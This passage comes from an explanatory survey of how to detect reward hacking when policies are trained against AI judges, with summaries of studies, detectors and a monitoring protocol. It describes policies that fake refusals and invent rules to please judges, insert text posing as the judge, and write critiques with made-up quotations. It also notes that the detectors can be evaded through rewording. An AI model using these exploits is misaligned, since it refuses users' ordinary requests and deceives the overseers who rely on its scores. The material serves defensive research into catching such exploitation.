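A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary responses did not predict whether policies would learn to exploit it. The 4-billion-parameter judge with imitated reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b less often than either 14-billion-parameter judge, yet only the policies trained with it kept improving by gpt-oss-120b's ratings. Policies hacked the score-only judges at every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Larger judges delayed the hacking, and a KL penalty did not prevent it.

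Only by reading the outputs did Liu, Yu and colleagues discover that a Llama-3.1-8B policy whose ratings were rising had learned to refuse ordinary requests. When asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it replied that the platform's rules forbid essays. It then wrote a fake end-of-response marker, praised the refusal and made up a rule against exactly this request. The researchers found the same strategy throughout the 100 outputs they inspected.

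These outputs also deceived GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. The benchmark Arena-Hard-V2 uses different requests from those in training and compares two responses instead of rating one. On its creative-writing part, GPT-4.1 still preferred the policy's responses to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which put the policy above Gemini 2.5. On the hard prompts, the policy won only 39% of the time. But another Llama policy, trained against a judge that compares pairs of responses, scored 91% on creative writing and 86% on hard prompts. It had learned to invent requirements that its own response met and add them to the user's request.

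This run would have passed the usual test, because the reward and the held-out rating both rose. The two judges were not independent, since one had learned from the other's reasoning. GPT-4.1 is a separate model, but it also comes from OpenAI, so the experiment does not show whether another company's judge would have been fooled. Disagreement between judges is still a useful warning, but exploitation can occur even when they agree. A better prompt may not help either, because gpt-oss-120b still accepted the fake refusals after the researchers rewrote its instructions to prevent this.

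Simpler checks would probably have worked. Counting refusals would have shown a sharp increase, although a search for identical outputs might have found nothing because the invented rules differed from prompt to prompt. The policies' ratings also rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, which is a good reason to read some outputs.

### Debate training

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) could measure hacking directly because their competition mathematics problems had known answers. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class against a frozen, weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which saw the problem and the solution but no reference answer. They did not use the known answers in this training.

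The reward kept rising, while accuracy rose and then fell. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and whether the solutions were correct declined steadily. In a post with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that a policy trained directly on the judge's rewards learned to hack the judge in every setup they tried.

The most striking exploit was text written as if it came from the judge or a critic. It appeared in about 90% of outputs when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The length of the judge's replies is therefore worth logging along with the length of the policy's outputs.

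In debate training, the policy also plays a critic who reads the solution and argues that it is wrong. The judge reads both and votes eight times. If six votes favour the solution, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when the judge saw only the solution and 77.3% when known answers supplied the reward, so debate closed 45% of the gap between those two baselines. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more useful because a developer would not know when to stop training on a task without known answers.

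Critics also hack judges: in early runs without a word limit, they won almost every debate with long critiques, and accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but also ruled out longer explanations that might have helped the judge. Critics still used bold type and capitals, and against a deliberately weakened judge they made up quotations from the solution. Two other remedies failed. Hacking came sooner when the judge compared two solutions instead of rating one, and a critic that did not train with the policy brought little or no benefit.

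Nobody has yet shown that this works for a similarity judge. A critic could point out that a translation leaves out a clause, but whether a passage sounds like Hardy can't be checked the way arithmetic can. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but wrong arguments to be harder to spot on subjective tasks. For such tasks, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful held-out judge as a proxy for the truth. Given the fake refusals, people would need to check that judge's ratings too.

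### What people and log-reading agents can find

People are poor at judging some kinds of similarity. AuthorMix's raters agreed on style only slightly more often than chance. But it is much easier to notice that a response refuses to write an essay, or that a recording has six seconds of extra silence, than to decide whether a paragraph resembles an author's writing. Human time is therefore better spent looking for exploits and comparing two checkpoints than rating likeness.

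A language-model agent can do some of the reading. Wang, Hao and colleagues tested this on six runs in which the policy had learned to exploit a known bias. Their agent saw the step number, prompt, output, score and rubric, but not which bias they had added. It compared early and late outputs, guessed at a shortcut, measured how common the shortcut was and then narrowed down when it had started. The agent found hacking in all six runs. Its estimate of the starting step was within 16 steps of the reference in five runs and 82 steps late in the sixth.

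Two simpler monitors that examined each step's outputs separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs, and access to the scores did not help. A change from almost no self-praise to self-praise in every answer is suspicious, even though one self-praising answer looks harmless. Because all six runs contained hacking, the comparison does not measure how often the agent raises false alarms.

### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

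Mahmoud and colleagues also found a stopping signal that needs no second judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt. They then measure how probable the policy finds those answers with the rubric and without it:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − the same average with the rubric

If the averages are −0.8 and −0.5, the gap is −0.3. The gap approaches zero as the policy learns to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would write if it could see the rubric.

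In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the held-out panel's reward (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training reward did not help detect exploitation with the weaker judge, because it kept rising almost to the last checkpoint.

The gap can't detect problems that the rubric doesn't cover. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the gap kept improving to the end, even though held-out judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model. For a style judge, a developer might replace the rubric with genuine passages by the author, but no experiment has tested that.

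### An encoder that separates hacked from honest runs

A small model can learn to recognise hacking if labelled examples exist. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, June 2026) describes an encoder with 14 million parameters, trained on trajectories (records of AI agents carrying out command-line tasks). Each trajectory has three yes/no labels: whether the agent earned the reward, whether it hacked the task, and whether someone had told it to hack. The encoder turns trajectories into embeddings that are further apart the more of their labels differ. A simple classifier then estimates the probability of a hack from the embedding.

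The table gives the share of hacks each detector catches when it flags 5% of honest trajectories. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random hack above a random honest trajectory, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | Agent's written reasoning | AUC | Hacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Visible | 0.947 | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 as judge | Visible | 0.951 | 71% |
| Same encoder | Removed at test time | 0.621 | 9% |
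| Encoder retrained without reasoning | Removed | 0.763 | 23% |

The encoder costs roughly a ten-thousandth as much per trajectory as GPT-5.4. Its test was also harder than GPT-5.4's because it included agents that had refused an instruction to hack. On the same trajectories as GPT-5.4, the encoder caught 91% of the hacks.

The detector relies heavily on what agents write about their plans. When a language model rewrote that reasoning in neutral terms, the detector missed 7 of 30 hacks it had previously caught. In an artificial sequence, changing a single token raised the estimated probability of a hack from 0.003 to 0.877. Using such a detector as part of the reward would be risky, because the policy could learn to change its wording instead of its behaviour. The hacks in the data also came from only three models, all told to hack, and a policy that learns an exploit through training may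 describe its actions quite differently.

Even if the error rates carry over, most alarms will be false when hacks are rare. If 1% of 10,000 trajectories are hacks, the encoder flags 83 of the 100 hacks and 495 honest trajectories, so only about one alarm in seven is correct. The share of trajectories flagged is more useful than any single alarm. If h is the share of hacks, the encoder flags about 5% + 78% × h of all trajectories, so a rise in flagged trajectories from 5% to 20% would suggest that about 19% are now hacks.

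### An alarm that also fired on improvement

A policy usually moves far from its starting point when it exploits its judge, but also when it learns a lot. A 2026 LessWrong post, *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, tested whether an alarm can distinguish exploitation from learning. In Wordle, a player guesses a hidden word and learns after each guess which letters are in the right place and which belong elsewhere. The true score rewarded solving the puzzle in few turns, while the flawed reward gave more credit for misplaced letters than for correctly placed ones.

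The alarm used 2,000 logged games by a trusted policy. Each game gets a weight w, which is the probability of its guesses under the new policy divided by their probability when the game was logged. With n games, the effective share that still says something about the new policy is

(sum of w)² / (n × sum of w²)

If four games all have a weight of 1, the share is 1. If one game has a weight of 10 and the other three each have a weight of 0.1, the share is about 0.27. The alarm fires when the share is below 0.05.

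| New policy | True score | Effective share | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly changed training settings | About the same | 0.64 | No |
| Further training on good play | Much higher | 0.03 | Yes |
| Training on games selected by the flawed reward | Lower | 0.12 | No |
| Three hacked policies | Lower | 0.00 | Yes |

The alarm measures distance from the trusted policy, though without the second policy it would have looked like a good detector of hacking. It also did not flag the third policy, which had simply become worse.

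A stricter control matched a benign policy to one of the hacked policies on the variance of the weights w by changing how randomly the benign policy chose its words. The matched policy had a higher true score than the trusted one, 0.347 against 0.256. To pass the test, a statistic from the logs had to follow the gap between flawed reward and true score clearly more closely than it followed the variance. None of the six statistics tested passed. Four of them, including the effective share, still tended to separate the hacked policy from the matched one in the expected direction, but the test gave no good reason to attribute the difference to hacking.

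The experiment used one small model and one random seed, and its hacked policies imitated a scripted cheater because seven attempts to produce hacking with GRPO had failed. Even so, a developer using any alarm based on distance, including KL divergence, needs to know how the alarm behaves on a policy that has changed a lot for good reasons.

One hacked policy solved 64.5% of puzzles, up from 53.0% before it learned to exploit the judge, but its true score fell from 0.245 to 0.207 because many of its games became longer. Someone monitoring only the solve rate would have chosen the hacked policy. An earlier candidate seemed to lower the true score by 0.051, but two repeats with the same hidden words for every policy gave changes of −0.002 and +0.002, and the result was withdrawn.

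### A protocol for one run

Suppose a developer trains a policy for 1,000 steps to write 300-word passages in a novelist's style, using a frozen embedding judge as the reward signal. The numbers below are invented, and other tasks would need different ones.

Before training, the developer sets aside 200 prompts and 200 genuine passages from books the judge has never seen. The held-out judge should have a different base model and different training data from the training judge, and neither judge should have been trained on the other's scores. The developer also fine-tunes a copy of the starting model on other genuine passages, without any judge. This benign control shows how much length, KL divergence and the other signs change when there is no reward to exploit.

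During training, the developer logs the step, prompt, full output and score, every failure to produce a score, and the KL divergence. Every 100 steps, the policy answers the same 200 prompts, and the developer compares the results with the genuine passages.

| | Genuine passages | Benign control | Step 0 | Step 300 | Step 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training judge | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
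| Held-out judge | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Average length in words | 300 | 296 | 285 | 304 | 318 |
| Share with the most common opening | 1% | 2% | 2% | 4% | 31% |
| Longest run of words copied from the author (average) | – | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Outputs without a score | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At each of these checks, someone reads the 20 highest-scoring outputs and 20 random ones. An exploit is most likely to appear first in the high-scoring outputs, and the random ones show how far it has spread. Twenty random outputs give a 95% chance of seeing an exploit that affects 14% of outputs. Before release, readers should read 300 random outputs from the chosen checkpoint, which gives the same chance of seeing an exploit that affects 1%. That is 90,000 words, so several people would share the work.

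The first 300 steps look healthy. By step 600, the training judge scores the policy's passages well above the novelist's own, the held-out score has stopped rising, and nearly a third of the passages open the same way. None of these signs proves exploitation, but together they justify pausing training. The developer then gives 100 pairs of passages to readers who know the novelist's work. Each pair contains one passage from step 300 and one from step 600, both written for the same prompt and shown in random order without labels.

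If the two checkpoints were equally good, readers would prefer the earlier one in 60 or more of the 100 pairs only about 3% of the time. Ten tests during a run would still produce at least one false alarm about a quarter of the time, so the developer should repeat any positive test with 100 new prompts. If readers prefer step 300 in 68 pairs and then in 65 of the new pairs, the developer is justified in stopping and going back to step 300. If readers show no preference and find no exploit, training can continue, with the next check after 50 steps instead of 100.

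A clear exploit justifies stopping training without a vote on which checkpoint reads better. This would be the case if most of the 20 highest-scoring passages were stock phrases strung together, like passage B in the first example. Before resuming from step 300, the developer should retrain the judge with the confirmed examples added to its training data, test it on different examples and search it for new false positives. If training resumed with the same judge, the policy would probably find the same exploit again.
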